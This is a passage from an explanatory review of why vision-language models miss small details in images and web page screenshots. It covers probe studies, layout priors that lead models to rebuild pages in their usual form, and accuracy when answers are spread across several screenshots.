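Coarse encoding seems to be the main reason models miss small objects. In the harsher condition, the gains levelled off only when Ge and colleagues enlarged objects to 6 to 12 times their size per side in the shrunken copy, while full resolution corresponds to only about 4 times. Even crops from the original image worked better when enlarged beyond full resolution, which adds no information. Results for text improved up to about 4 times and then got worse. The simpler fixes did relatively better when targets were larger or images were closer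 to full size, so distraction may be a bigger problem than missing detail when a page reaches the model at full size.

Repeating the existing tokens fixed only 4% to 19% of the cases in the harsher condition. This range is better read as a minimum for how often the detail was present but unused, because a language model that failed to use the tokens the first time could easily fail again. The zoom experiment also gave the models the region to look at. When the models had to choose the region themselves, their boxes covered the target on only 19% to 62% of the questions.

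### What BlindTest's probes found

BlindTest provides the best-known evidence that models have information they don't use. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues drew images for seven simple tasks: counting the intersections of two lines, judging whether two circles overlap, naming a circled letter, counting overlapping shapes, counting nested squares, counting the rows and columns of a grid, and following coloured paths between stations. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 58%, compared with 24% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, at 77.8%. The researchers expected people to score 100%.

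Image size made little difference on most tasks. Adding space between letters or shapes helped much more, in some cases raising accuracy to almost 100%, so the models understood the questions and could count, but they couldn't tell close or overlapping shapes apart.

To find out whether the encoder or the language model was responsible, the team used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the encoder's output. They ran 8,880 images of two circles through a frozen encoder and averaged the lists of numbers for all the patches into one list, *x*. The probe then learned a weight for each number, so that it answers "overlapping" when

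*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b* > 0.

A weighted sum can do little visual processing, so if it gives the right answer on new images, the encoder must already have recorded the difference in a form that is easy to extract.

The probes on the encoders of two small models, LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B and Phi-3.5, scored at least 99.47% on both tasks, the two circles and the crossing lines. The full models scored 73% and 84% on the circles, where guessing gives 50%, and 33% and 38% on the lines, where guessing gives 33%. The probes did equally well on the output of the layer that passes the image to the language model, so the information wasn't lost there either.

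A second comparison supports the same conclusion. The smallest and largest LLaVA-OneVision models use the same type of encoder, but their language models have 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. The smaller model averaged 18.8% on BlindTest and the larger 45.9%. Most of that difference presumably comes from training and from how well the language model uses the encoder's output.

Later models have improved, but not dramatically. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 72.8%, against 58.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The version of Gemini 2.0 Flash that reasons before answering scored 71.6%, so longer reasoning didn't help. Wizwand's leaderboard, *Visual Reasoning on VLMsAreBlind*, lists results from April 2026 for small models, including GPT-5 Nano (40.2%) and Qwen3-VL-8B (61.9%). Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, beats GPT-4o's 2024 score of 50.2%. The leaderboard has no large 2026 models,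 so we can't tell from it whether GPT-5.5 or GPT-6 Astra still fails at these tasks.

### Colours, materials and layers

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs. When a model answered wrongly, they checked the visual tokens covering the object. They passed each token's numbers through the language model's output layer, which ranks every word in its vocabulary, and measured whether the right word, such as "yellow", ranked above alternatives such as "red" and "blue". A small classifier combined these rankings from all the layers. In both models the visual tokens come before the question, so their contents can't depend on it.

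The probe found the evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Some of those findings could be false, so the researchers also calculated a lower bound. They added noise to the object and counted how often the probe then found nothing. If *m* is the share of errors with no detected evidence and *m*′ is the same share after adding noise, the true share of errors with unused evidence is at least

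1 − *m* / *m*′.

For LLaVA, *m* is 15.6%, and the published bound of 77.5% implies that *m*′ is about 69%. The bound for Qwen is 61.0%. The formula assumes the probe reports missing evidence at least as often when the evidence is absent as when noise partly hides it.

The researchers then increased the language model's attention to the object, which corrected 25% of the errors where the probe had found evidence and 12% of the others. The difference supports their diagnosis, but three-quarters of the errors with supposedly unused evidence remained even after this change.

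Studies of the language model's layers have similar findings. Zhou and colleagues found that the middle layers of three models already held the evidence for the right answer, but this evidence had little effect on the output until the last layers. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports that, on tasks that involve dividing an image into regions, visual information builds up over the first two-thirds of the language model and then drops steeply. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) probed models on diagrams, and its title states the same conclusion.

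Other experiments suggest that more of the detail is lost in the encoder. Gou, Felemban and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can Vision Language Models See Image Details?*, trained models to predict the colour values of individual pixels. The models struggled when the encoder was kept fixed and improved markedly when it was trained along with the other parts. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) probed the encoders of six models on 83 images to which one model's answers were insensitive. The probes did worse on these images than on a control set, where they scored 0.86 to 0.91, which suggests that the encoders had captured less of the relevant detail.

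Dahou, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious*, also blamed the encoder, but their test is weaker. They gave encoders grids in which one item differed in colour, size or orientation, and checked which of several sentences best matched each encoder's output. With the best encoder, the matched sentence was correct for 55.3% of the drawn grids, against 24.6% for guessing. But GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL-72B scored about 89 out of 100 on the same grids, on a slightly different measure. The encoders in those two models must have recorded the differences, so matching sentences probably misses information that encoders hold.

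### What a probe can't prove

A successful probe shows that a classifier trained on that exact question can extract the information. The BlindTest probes were trained on thousands of labelled pictures of circles, and a language model gets no comparable training for most questions about a page. A probe trained on circles close together also worked on circles far apart, but a probe trained on distant circles did poorly on close ones. A language model that had learned about overlap mostly from easy examples could fail in the same way, even if all the information was present.

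A probe can also give correct answers without detecting the detail being tested. If a program generates pages in which misaligning a button also changes the margin below it, a probe could learn the margin and appear to detect alignment. Testing on pages from another source would reveal this, but testing on more pages from the same program wouldn't.

A probe's failure to recover a detail also proves little. According to *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), a low probe score shows limited recovery, "not necessarily absent information". Averaging all the patches into one list of numbers, as the BlindTest probes did, could hide the position of a small icon that individual patches record accurately.

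### Failing to see or failing to know

A model can also see something clearly but lack the knowledge to answer. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) used a series of checks to sort the errors of four open models. The questions were about celebrities, landmarks, logos, paintings, plants and animals, and each required a fact the image doesn't show, such as where an insect is native.

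The researchers first tested whether the model recognised the subject of the picture, which meant answering yes to the right name and no to three wrong ones. If it passed but had answered the original question wrongly, they asked again with the name in the question. A model that then answered correctly had the fact stored but hadn't retrieved it from the picture, while one that failed again presumably lacked the fact. The ranges below cover the four models.

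| Outcome | Celebrities, landmarks, logos, paintings | Plants and animals |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't recognise the subject | 9.2–22.7% | 6.4–26.4% |
| Recognised it, answered correctly only when given the name | 14.4–21.0% | 13.0–21.3% |
| Recognised it, failed even when given the name | 36.8–37.7% | 50.7–63.8% |
| Answered correctly (best model) | 34.9% | 20.8% |

Missing knowledge was usually the largest category. A fifth outcome, loss of visual evidence, came only from images that Vo and colleagues had deliberately degraded until the model stopped recognising the subject, so the results don't show how often it happens in ordinary images. The recognition check may also be too easy, because each wrong name was a random one of the same kind, such as another mammal, which a model could reject with only a rough impression of the animal. Some errors counted as missing knowledge may therefore be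 failures to see the detail.

On a page, this matters for recognising a logo or knowing what an icon does. Judging whether two buttons line up requires no outside knowledge, so errors there must come from the image, the encoder or how the language model uses the encoder's output. A researcher could still apply the method by putting the buttons' coordinates in the question and asking again. If the model then answered correctly, it could compare positions but hadn't extracted them from the picture.

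### Which page details does the evidence cover?

It is well established that small text on long captures and large screens is lost on the way in, because Vohra and Xu tested current commercial models under the services' real limits. Judging by the arithmetic, small differences in font weight should disappear even sooner, but the eye exam used one typeface on a blank background and didn't test weight. For small icons, coarse encoding is the more likely problem, given the token-span results and the gains from enlarging pixels the model had already received.

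For colour, the best evidence suggests the detail is present but unused. That evidence comes from whole objects in photographs and two models with 7 billion parameters, so it may not extend to a faint change in a button's gradient. For gaps and overlaps, the evidence comes from BlindTest's circles and lines on white canvases, and from two of the smallest models available. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues argue that if small models' encoders hold the information, larger ones probably do too. That is reasonable for circles, but it is little evidence that an encoder captures the difference between adjacent gaps of 12 and 16 pixels on a page with hundreds of other elements, where it has far more to record in each token.

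None of these experiments tested alignment between elements on real pages, the most common type of error among the FullFront questions that every 2025 model failed. A probe for alignment would have to predict positions. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) built such probes for charts, training each to predict the coordinates of one object and testing it on combinations of coordinates absent from its training data. The same method could work for buttons, since a program can shift a button by a known number of pixels and render the page at full size and at 768 pixels wide.

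Such a test would have to use an open model, because outside researchers can't read the encoder outputs of GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8. With those models, they can only vary the image and compare the answers. That is enough to detect whether an image was shrunk, but it seldom shows whether the encoder lost a detail or the language model failed to use it.

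## Why can a model misjudge a page and still rebuild it correctly?

Most pages follow conventions, so a model that writes a conventional layout will usually get details right, whether or not it saw them. One FullFront page has the title "NAVI PILLAY" with a small tag, "Human Rights Advocates", directly above it. Every 2025 model with full results wrongly answered a question about where the tag sits relative to the title and subtitle, yet several of them put it in the right place when they rebuilt the page in code. Designers often set a small label above a headline, so a typical page header would have been correct here.

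### The same 100 details in answers and in code

Sun and colleagues compared each model's answers with its code on 100 of the questions about synthetic pages. They recorded whether the model had picked the right option, then checked by hand whether its rebuilt page got the same detail right.

| Model | Both right | Only the code right | Only the answer right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48 | 31 | 6 | 15 |
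| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 44 | 36 | 3 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39 | 25 | 5 | 31 |
| GPT-4o | 32 | 21 | 13 | 34 |
| InternVL3-78B | 25 | 8 | 23 | 44 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22 | 10 | 28 | 40 |

GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-VL gave almost the same number of correct answers, 54 and 50, but GPT-5 got 79 of the details right in code, while Qwen2.5-VL got only 32.

Perception and coding skill clearly go together to some extent, so Sun and colleagues' description of them as decoupled is too strong. GPT-5 rebuilt a detail correctly 89% of the time when it had answered a question about it correctly and 67% of the time when it hadn't. For Qwen2.5-VL, the figures were 44% and 20%. One possible reason is that some details are easier both to see and to build.

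Their other evidence for decoupling is that a model's rebuilt pages get about the same overall score whether the model answered the question correctly or not. GPT-5's pages averaged 8.4 out of 10 for visual similarity after correct answers and 8.5 after wrong ones. This is unsurprising, because the question is about one detail and the score covers the whole page.

The difference between GPT-5's answers and its code may also come partly from how each was graded. Each answer option combines several claims, whereas someone checking a rebuilt page by eye looks at one detail and could easily accept spacing that is a few pixels off.

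### Why the usual layout is a good bet

CSS, the language that controls a page's appearance, makes regular layouts easy to write. One short instruction spaces a row of links evenly, and the browser calculates the positions. Moving a single link by four pixels takes an extra instruction. In one of the 100 questions, GPT-5 claimed that the gap between "PORTFOLIO" and "BIOGRAPHY" in a menu was larger than the other gaps, but its code spaced the menu evenly, which matched the page.

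A model that assumes a regular layout will also nearly always be right. *LaTCoder* (2025) reports that only 11 of the 485 pages in Design2Code, a set of real web pages for testing code generation, have misaligned or unevenly spaced elements.

A rough calculation shows how strongly this favours the convention. The odds that a page is regular are 474 to 11, or about 43 to 1. Suppose a model measures an offset of *d* pixels between two buttons, and its measurement error is normally distributed with standard deviation *s*. A real offset can make that measurement more likely than level buttons would by a factor of at most

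*e*^(*d*² / 2*s*²).

This factor exceeds 43 only if *d* is more than about 2.7 × *s*. For the model imagined earlier, which clicks well but misplaces each button by about 10 pixels, *s* is about 14 pixels, so it should assume the buttons are level unless it measures an offset of at least 39 pixels. For someone who zooms in and measures to within half a pixel, the threshold is about 1.4 pixels.

The odds describe whole pages, so for any one pair of buttons they favour the convention even more. Models don't calculate these odds explicitly, but training on millions of ordinary pages probably pushes them to favour the convention too. The resulting layout prior works well on average but fails when a designer has deliberately broken the pattern.

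Such a prior can distort answers as well as code, and it probably misled the two InternVL models that called the unevenly spaced social media icons even. But it can't explain GPT-5's mistake about the menu, because the model reported an irregularity where the spacing was regular. When a page is regular, the wrong answer options have to describe flaws that don't exist, and a model with an imprecise view of the page may believe one of them. A model that is only asked to rebuild the page isn't given these false descriptions.

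### Moving one button

Sun and colleagues tested the layout-prior explanation on cases in which GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash had answered wrongly but written correct code. They changed only the detail in question on each page, such as an element's width, position or alignment, and had the models rebuild the whole page with the same prompt and settings. The change was missing from GPT-5's rebuilt page in 21 of 31 cases, and from Gemini 2.5 Flash's in 18 of 25.

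In one case, the researchers moved a Search button slightly down, and GPT-5 put it back in line with the input box. In another, they made a more noticeable change by moving the middle block of a features section up, and GPT-5 reproduced the shift.

The edited pages were new, so the models couldn't have seen them in training, which makes it less likely that they got the original details right by reciting memorised pages. This doesn't show what happens inside the model, and Sun and colleagues don't claim that it does. GPT-5 may not have noticed that the Search button had moved, or it may have noticed and treated the move as a mistake to correct. Asking it about the edited page would help distinguish between these explanations.

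The rates are also uncertain. GPT-5's 68% comes from 31 cases and has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 50% to 81%. All the cases involved details the model had already misjudged, so it would probably ignore a smaller share of changes to details in general.

Memorised positions may still matter in other tasks. *GUI-Perturbed* (2026) reports that, after a change of zoom, models clicked on whatever now occupied the target's original position.

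### Filling in one missing number

Nguyen, Chaparro and Mastropaolo (2026) isolate the same problem in code in *Pattern over Pixels*. They took 30 Design2Code pages with repeated elements, such as a stack of cards or a list of menu entries, and changed the width of one card or the font size of one piece of text to 80%, 90%, 110% or 120% of the normal value. The model received the screenshot and the code with that number blanked out, and had to fill it in with a multiple of ten. The table shows how often each model gave the right number and how often it answered 100%, the value of the element's neighbours.

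| Model | Card width: right | Card width: 100% | Font size: right | Font size: 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex-5.3 | 68.6% | 26.4% | 13.9% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.4% | 81.9% | 0.8% | 96.1% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 8.3% | 69.4% | 10.3% | 66.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.1% | 83.3% | 8.9% | 79.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.4% | 87.8% | 5.6% | 88.1% |

The models reverted to the pattern more often when the change was harder to see. On cards, they answered 100% about half the time when the true width was 80%, but 82% of the time when it was 110%. A prior would have this effect, because it influences answers most when the visual evidence is weak.

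But the test probably exaggerates the effect compared with rebuilding a page from a screenshot alone. The models could see the code for the neighbouring elements, which were all set to 100%, and a programmer who glanced only at the code would guess 100% too. The test also has no human baseline, and people might well miss some of the 10% changes in font size.

Claude and Gemini models explained their answers in 237 of the cases in which they wrongly answered 100%, and the researchers used a language model to sort the explanations. In 59%, the model wrote that the altered element looked like its neighbours. In 26%, it mentioned only the code. In the remaining 15%, it described the difference but then disregarded it. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 estimated one card's width at about 118%, which rounds to the correct 120%, but answered 100% to match the other cards.

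Failing to register the difference was four times as common as overriding it. These figures mostly reflect one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote 192 of the explanations. A written explanation may also leave out what determined the answer.

### Five-legged pumas and four-striped logos

Several teams have tested the same reliance on expectation by altering familiar images. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) added a fifth leg to a puma and a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. Five models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered every question about the original images correctly. They answered 17% correctly on the altered images, and 76% of their answers were what someone would expect without looking closely. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%.

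One part of that test needs no knowledge of the world. It uses grids in which the number of marks per cell follows a regular pattern, except in one altered cell. Models counted the marks in that cell correctly 22% of the time and gave the number that would fit the pattern 43% of the time. The altered cell is much like a card on a page that differs from the others in its row.

Newer models still make these mistakes. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of images, one normal and one with an unusual number of parts, such as a rabbit with four ears. Sixteen models averaged 91.6% on the normal images and 49.5% on the altered ones, and they gave the usual number in 77% of their errors on the altered images. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, though each human answer was the majority vote of 25 people. Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, fell from 96.9% to 47.5%.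 The researchers switched off the models' reasoning for these scores.

Models gave the usual number in about two-thirds of cases when a part was missing, but in no more than 36% when there was an extra part. A missing divider or icon on a web page may likewise be easier to overlook than an added one, although nobody has tested this.

Models misjudge pages partly because they don't use everything they see. Qwen3-VL-8B's attention to the altered parts was 35% higher when it answered correctly than when it answered wrongly. But artificially strengthening attention to those parts raised the accuracy of 14 open models by only 3.3 points on average, so weak attention can account for only a small share of the errors.

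Models don't always answer according to what they expect. In *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025), they scored over 80% when asked the colour of "this" object, even when the colour was unusual. A large coloured area is easy to see, whereas counting parts or noticing a small shift requires the precise perception that models lack. The wording of the question also matters. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on original images to 46.7% on altered ones, but the prompts first reminded the model of the usual answer, which probably made the drop larger.

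Image generators appear to have the same tendency. Vo, Dang and colleagues report that Gemini 2.0 Flash often drew the usual four rings when asked for an Audi with five rings in its logo. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that reviewers accepted 89% of the altered images Gemini generated with an unusual colour, but only 36% of those with an unusual count. Some of the rejected images were just ambiguous or badly drawn.

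### Right answers, wrong code

Qwen2.5-VL's most common mismatch was the opposite of GPT-5's, with a correct answer but incorrect code. For example, it answered that "Arrangement Dimensions" was to the left of "Care Instructions" in the same row, but its code put one above the other. Sun and colleagues' second experiment suggests that coding ability is not the main bottleneck for open models, although they say it is.

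Researchers took the cases in which an open model had answered correctly but written wrong code, and had the model rebuild the whole page again with a crop of the relevant region alongside the full page. Qwen2.5-VL corrected the detail in 22 of 28 cases, and InternVL3 in 18 of 23. In the cases they corrected, the models must already have been able to write the right code.

The crop may have helped by enlarging the region or by showing which part of the page mattered, although the multiple-choice question already named the elements to compare. A model rebuilding a page gets no such hint and has to notice every detail itself. Sun and colleagues didn't test a crop of an irrelevant region, so some of the corrections could also have come simply from a second attempt with a different input.

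Crops helped much less on the altered photographs. Sun, Tu and colleagues tested eight models with crops and with enlarged views of the relevant region. The better of the two raised GPT-5's accuracy by 4.5 points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 11.8. Five of the six open models lost accuracy even with the better view, and the sixth gained half a point.

The two results are compatible. The researchers gave web page crops only to models that had already answered the question correctly, so those models could evidently see the detail. The researchers also tried crops only where the code had been wrong, so they couldn't observe a crop making correct code wrong.

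Sun and colleagues later retested newer models on answers and code, but not on edits or crops. Claude Opus 4.8 got about 14 in 100 synthetic-page questions wrong, so it could combine a wrong answer with correct code on at most about 14, compared with 36 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its code for whole pages was closer to the reference, scoring 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, up from 0.64. It is unknown whether Opus 4.8 would leave a Search button out of line if someone had moved it slightly. Claude Opus 4.6, released earlier in 2026, restored the pattern in 88% of the cases in *Pattern over Pixels*.

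## What happens when the answer lies in one of several screenshots?

Models make slightly more mistakes when they have to find the right page before judging a detail on it. On FullFront, GPT-5.5 scored 86.8% on questions about one real page and 85.3% when the page was one of several. Older models' scores fell by up to 9 points. Scores fall further when the answer depends on several images at once.

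### Two to four pages in one image

FullFront has 150 questions of this kind, two for each of 75 sets of screenshots from the real pages. Sun and colleagues call them multi-window questions, but the windows are separate screenshots that don't overlap.

One question is about the layout of the course cards for "Personal Productivity". The correct answer is that the price tags are level with one another. All the models chose an option that puts the "Bestseller" tag above the course title, but the tag is at the bottom of the card.

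Sun and colleagues think the models have trouble both finding the cards and judging them, but a wrong answer doesn't show which step failed. Four models guessing blindly would all pick the same option only once in 64 tries, so these models probably either found the cards and misjudged them or shared an expectation about where such tags go.

The table compares these scores with those on single real pages. The last column shows how many more wrong answers there were than expected from the single-page score.

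| Who answered | Single real page | Multi-window | Extra wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 37.3% | 11 in 150 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54.6% | 45.3% | 14 in 150 |
| GPT-5 | 58.2% | 54.7% | 5 in 150 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 62.8% | 61.3% | 2 in 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.2% | 82.7% | 2 in 150 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.8% | 85.3% | 2 in 150 |
| Human experts | 97% | 94% | 1 or 2 in 50 |

GPT-5.5 is about 9 points behind the experts on multi-window questions and 10 points behind on single pages, so the extra screenshots don't seem to widen the gap. But the experts answered only 50 multi-window questions and got 47 right, which gives their score a 95% confidence interval of about 84% to 98%. On the same 50 questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 24 right and OpenAI's o1 got 21.

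### How often did the models find the right page?

A simple calculation can separate finding the page from judging the detail. Suppose a model finds the right screenshot a share *L* of the time and then does as well as it would on a single page. The rest of the time it guesses among four options. Its accuracy is then

multi-window accuracy = *L* × single-page accuracy + (1 − *L*) × 0.25,

which gives

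*L* = (multi-window accuracy − 0.25) / (single-page accuracy − 0.25).

The ratio is 0.203 / 0.296, or about 0.69, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.89 for GPT-5, and 0.98 for GPT-5.5. Taken literally, these ratios mean that Claude 3.7 Sonnet looked at the wrong page almost a third of the time and GPT-5.5 almost never did.

The calculation assumes that the multi-window questions are as hard as the others, that details are as visible in the joined image, and that a model looking at the wrong page guesses at random. The last assumption is doubtful because wrong options can look right. If a model looking at the wrong page were right only 10% of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's *L* would be 0.79.

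Some of the results are also implausible. The formula gives 0.96 for the experts, which would mean that they failed to find the right screenshot more often than GPT-5.5. InternVL3-78B gets 0.91, far above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and LLaVA-OneVision-72B gets 0.29. LLaVA scored less than 6 points lower on multiple windows than on single pages, but its single-page score was so close to chance that even a small drop greatly reduces *L*.

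Sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 0.4 to 0.95 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.65 to 1 for GPT-5. The values of *L* illustrate how the two steps combine, but they don't measure how often models find the page.

### Harder questions or smaller pages?

With 150 questions and an accuracy near 45%, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 9-point drop barely exceeds that, and GPT-5's 3.5-point drop is well within it.

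The better evidence is that all 14 models with full results did worse on the multi-window questions. If each model had been equally likely to do better or worse, independently of the others, all 14 would do worse about once in 16,000 times. But the models all answered the same 150 questions and tend to fail the same ones, so a set that happened to be a little harder than average would lower every score.

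The sizes of the score drops fit this explanation well. The ten older models' average error rate rose by 12%, from 52.3% on single-page questions to 58.4% on multi-window ones. GPT-5.5's rose by 11%, from 13.2% to 14.7%, and Claude Opus 4.8's by 10%. The newest models lost fewer points mainly because they made fewer errors to begin with. The scores would look much the same if every model always found the right page but made about a tenth more errors on multi-window questions.

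Joining the screenshots may also have hidden some of the details. Suppose two full-HD screenshots sit side by side in an image of 3840 × 1080 pixels. Under Anthropic's size limits, an older model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet would receive each page 784 pixels wide, compared with 1,456 for a page sent on its own. A four-pixel vertical offset between two buttons would shrink to about 1.6 pixels instead of 3. Claude Opus 4.8 would receive each page 1,288 pixels wide, so it would lose less detail. The FullFront screenshots vary in size, so the real figures will differ.

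A model could therefore find the right page every time and still do worse. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher could ask each question three ways: with the joined image, with the right screenshot alone at the same reduced size, and with that screenshot at its usual size. Any gap in accuracy between the first two would come from the search, and any gap between the last two would come from shrinking.

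### One relevant image among many

Experiments that vary the number of irrelevant images suggest that having to search for the relevant one reduces accuracy relatively little. In *More Images, More Problems?*, Das, Bulat and colleagues (2026) had models count objects, such as potted plants, across sets of photographs. When one photograph contained the objects, the accuracy of the open model LLaVA-OneVision fell from 79.0% with one irrelevant photograph to 66.5% with 34. When the objects were spread over two photographs, it fell from 75.0% to 12.5%.

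FullFront's sets have at most three irrelevant pages, so a similar effect there would be small. But the photographs are easier to tell apart than web pages, and the models in this study date from 2024.

Das and colleagues also found that the length of the input hurt these models more than the number of images. Averaging neighbouring visual tokens, which made the sequence four to eight times shorter, improved the models' counting. Blurring the photographs while keeping the same number of tokens didn't improve it, so the gain came from the shorter sequence and not from the loss of information. Averaging tokens would probably be harmful on a page, where it could erase a four-pixel offset. The researchers note that tasks with extremely small details may need a different approach.

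Reading tests allow a cleaner comparison because the same content can appear as text or as an image. *ReadBench* (Clavié and Brand, 2025) turned existing text tests into images of A4 pages, leaving the questions as text, and compared each model's score with its score on the plain text. The table shows how much the scores fell, by number of pages.

| Model | 1 page | 2–3 pages | 4–5 pages | 6–7 pages | 8 or more |
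|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.3% | 26.9% | 24.3% | 2.7% | 23.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 2.5% | 7.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.0% | 11.5% | 7.3% | 1.3% | 5.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 5.7% | 7.0% | 8.5% | 8.5% | 16.5% |
| Average of all nine models | 4.4% | 12.2% | 12.8% | 8.0% | 14.1% |

Clavié and Brand conclude that performance declines sharply over several pages. The average loss nearly triples after the first page but doesn't rise steadily from there, and two Gemini models account for much of the jump. Without them, the average loss is 4.8% on one page and 7.5% on two or three.

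The kind of test also changes with length. Many of the one-page items are multiple-choice knowledge questions with only the answer options shown as an image, while the longer items require finding facts in a text. On BABILong, one of the fact-finding tests, the nine models lost an average of 8.0% on a single page and 12.4% over all lengths. Part of the loss that seems to come from extra pages is therefore due to the change in task.

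Page resolution made little difference to Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is unsurprising because even at the lowest setting the capital letters were almost 9 pixels tall, about twice the height that the best models in Vohra and Xu's eye exam needed. These results are about legible text, and finding a sentence in several pages is a different task from judging whether two buttons on one of them are level.

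### Answers that need several screenshots

Some questions about web pages have no single right screenshot. Wang, Sunkara and colleagues (2024), in *WebQuest*, asked models to combine information from several shops, restaurants or travel sites, for example by adding up prices. Their test has three parts:

- 542 questions about one screenshot
- 307 questions that require all of three to five screenshots
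- questions about a whole browsing session, with about 16 screenshots on average, of which about three matter

GPT-4V, the best model, scored 57.4% on the first part, 44.0% on the second and 40.8% on the third. The four leading models, which also included Gemini Flash and two Claude 3 models, averaged 46%, 32% and 31%. Their average fell 14 points when they went from one screenshot to about four, but less than two points more when a dozen irrelevant screenshots were added. Gemini Flash and Claude 3 Opus did better on whole sessions than on the smaller sets.

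This matches the counting experiment, in which combining images was much harder than ignoring irrelevant ones. WebQuest is weaker evidence, however, because each part has different questions. Contractors wrote the questions for the first two parts, and the researchers wrote the browsing sessions. WebQuest also has no human scores, so we can't tell how much people's scores would fall too.

In the second part, accuracy didn't clearly fall as the number of screenshots rose from three to five, but it did fall as the number of items on them grew. Counting was the hardest kind of question. In one example, none of the models correctly counted the dishes and drinks on several restaurant menus. Although the question seems to be about arithmetic, the models failed at fine-grained perception. They didn't notice that some lines were subheadings, even though their colour and font set them apart.

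Agents that have to operate the pages do worse still. According to *DashboardQA* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered 40.8% of questions about interactive data dashboards when it also received a text listing of the screen's elements. On questions that span several dashboards, it scored 15.2%, the highest of any agent. These agents also had to click through the dashboards and plan their steps, so the low score can't be attributed to perception alone.

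A model's ability to use several images probably depends a great deal on its training. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes a version of the language model GLM-5.2 that was trained to use images only on single-image examples. On single-image tasks, seeing the image raised its accuracy by as much as 24 points. On eight tasks with several images, seeing them raised accuracy by only 1.8 points, from 37.8% to 39.6%, and 44.5% of the responses contained no usable answer, compared with 1.7% without the images. Training on one image at a time didn't teach the model to compare images, so older models' difficulties with several screenshots may partly reflect what they were trained on.

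### Finding a detail that the question doesn't name

FullFront's questions name what to look for, such as the "Personal Productivity" cards, but those in *DiCoBench* (Li and Peng, 2026) do not. Each of its 765 questions shows two detailed photographs, close to 2,000 pixels in size on average, and asks what differs between them or what they have in common. The relevant region covers less than 5% of the image. One of the five options is that there is no visible difference or nothing in common, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

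People scored 98.3%, Gemini 3 Pro 58.1%, GPT-5 42.6% and GPT-4o 29.0%. After allowing for lucky guesses, GPT-5 could answer about 28% of these questions, compared with 40% of FullFront's multi-window questions. This test did not include the newer models whose multi-window scores on FullFront nearly matched their single-page scores, so it is unclear how far they have closed this gap.

The kind of difference affected models' scores much more than people's. Gemini 3 Pro scored 89.5% when a small object had been swapped, added or removed, but 49.4% when only a property such as its colour or material had changed. People scored 98.9% and 97.6%. Property changes are more relevant to web pages, since a button stays in place when its font weight or shade changes. Several open models scored exactly 20% on questions about whether objects in two photographs belong together, such as a lock and its key,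 because they almost always answered that the photographs had nothing in common.

Li and Peng also tested how much of the difficulty comes from the search. They took a tenth of the questions, marked the relevant regions by hand, and gave the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B only those regions. Its accuracy rose significantly, and rose further when they enlarged the crops to the size of the original photographs, so the model had struggled both to find the details and to see them at their original size. The test had no single-image version, so the results don't show how the second image affects accuracy.

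The human score depends heavily on time. Li and Peng recruited eight PhD students and assigned two to each condition, which were limits of 30, 60 and 120 seconds and no limit. With little time, the students' lead over the best models narrowed, and with more time they became almost perfect. The 98.3% seems to come from the pair without a limit, which would make it the score of only two people.

Li and Peng suggest that models, too, might do better with more computation. The evidence from pairs of web pages is mixed. In DiffSpot, Zhang and colleagues tested versions of Qwen3-VL with and without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning raised the share of changes that the largest version found from 5.1% to 19.3%, but barely helped a smaller one, which went from 9.3% to 9.7%. Without reasoning, the largest version reported almost no differences on any pair, so reasoning may have helped it see more,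 or only made it more likely to report differences.

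## What happens when one screen holds many windows or a crowded layout?

Adding windows to a desktop barely affects the better models as long as the element they have to click stays fully visible. Covering part of that element does much more harm. In a 2026 test, three small open models found more than 75% of fully visible targets but fewer than 20% of those at least half hidden by another window. There is little evidence about larger models. Crowded pages without overlap also cause many errors, though the number of columns affects the newest models much less than it affected GPT-4o.

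### Desktops made from screenshots

On a real desktop, application windows often overlap and hide parts of the elements behind them, which is called occlusion. FullFront's multi-window questions don't include occlusion. ScreenSpot-Pro includes some desktops with several windows, but only as people happened to arrange them. *WinDeskGround* (Zhao, Chen and Wang, 2026) uses generated desktops to control how the windows are arranged.

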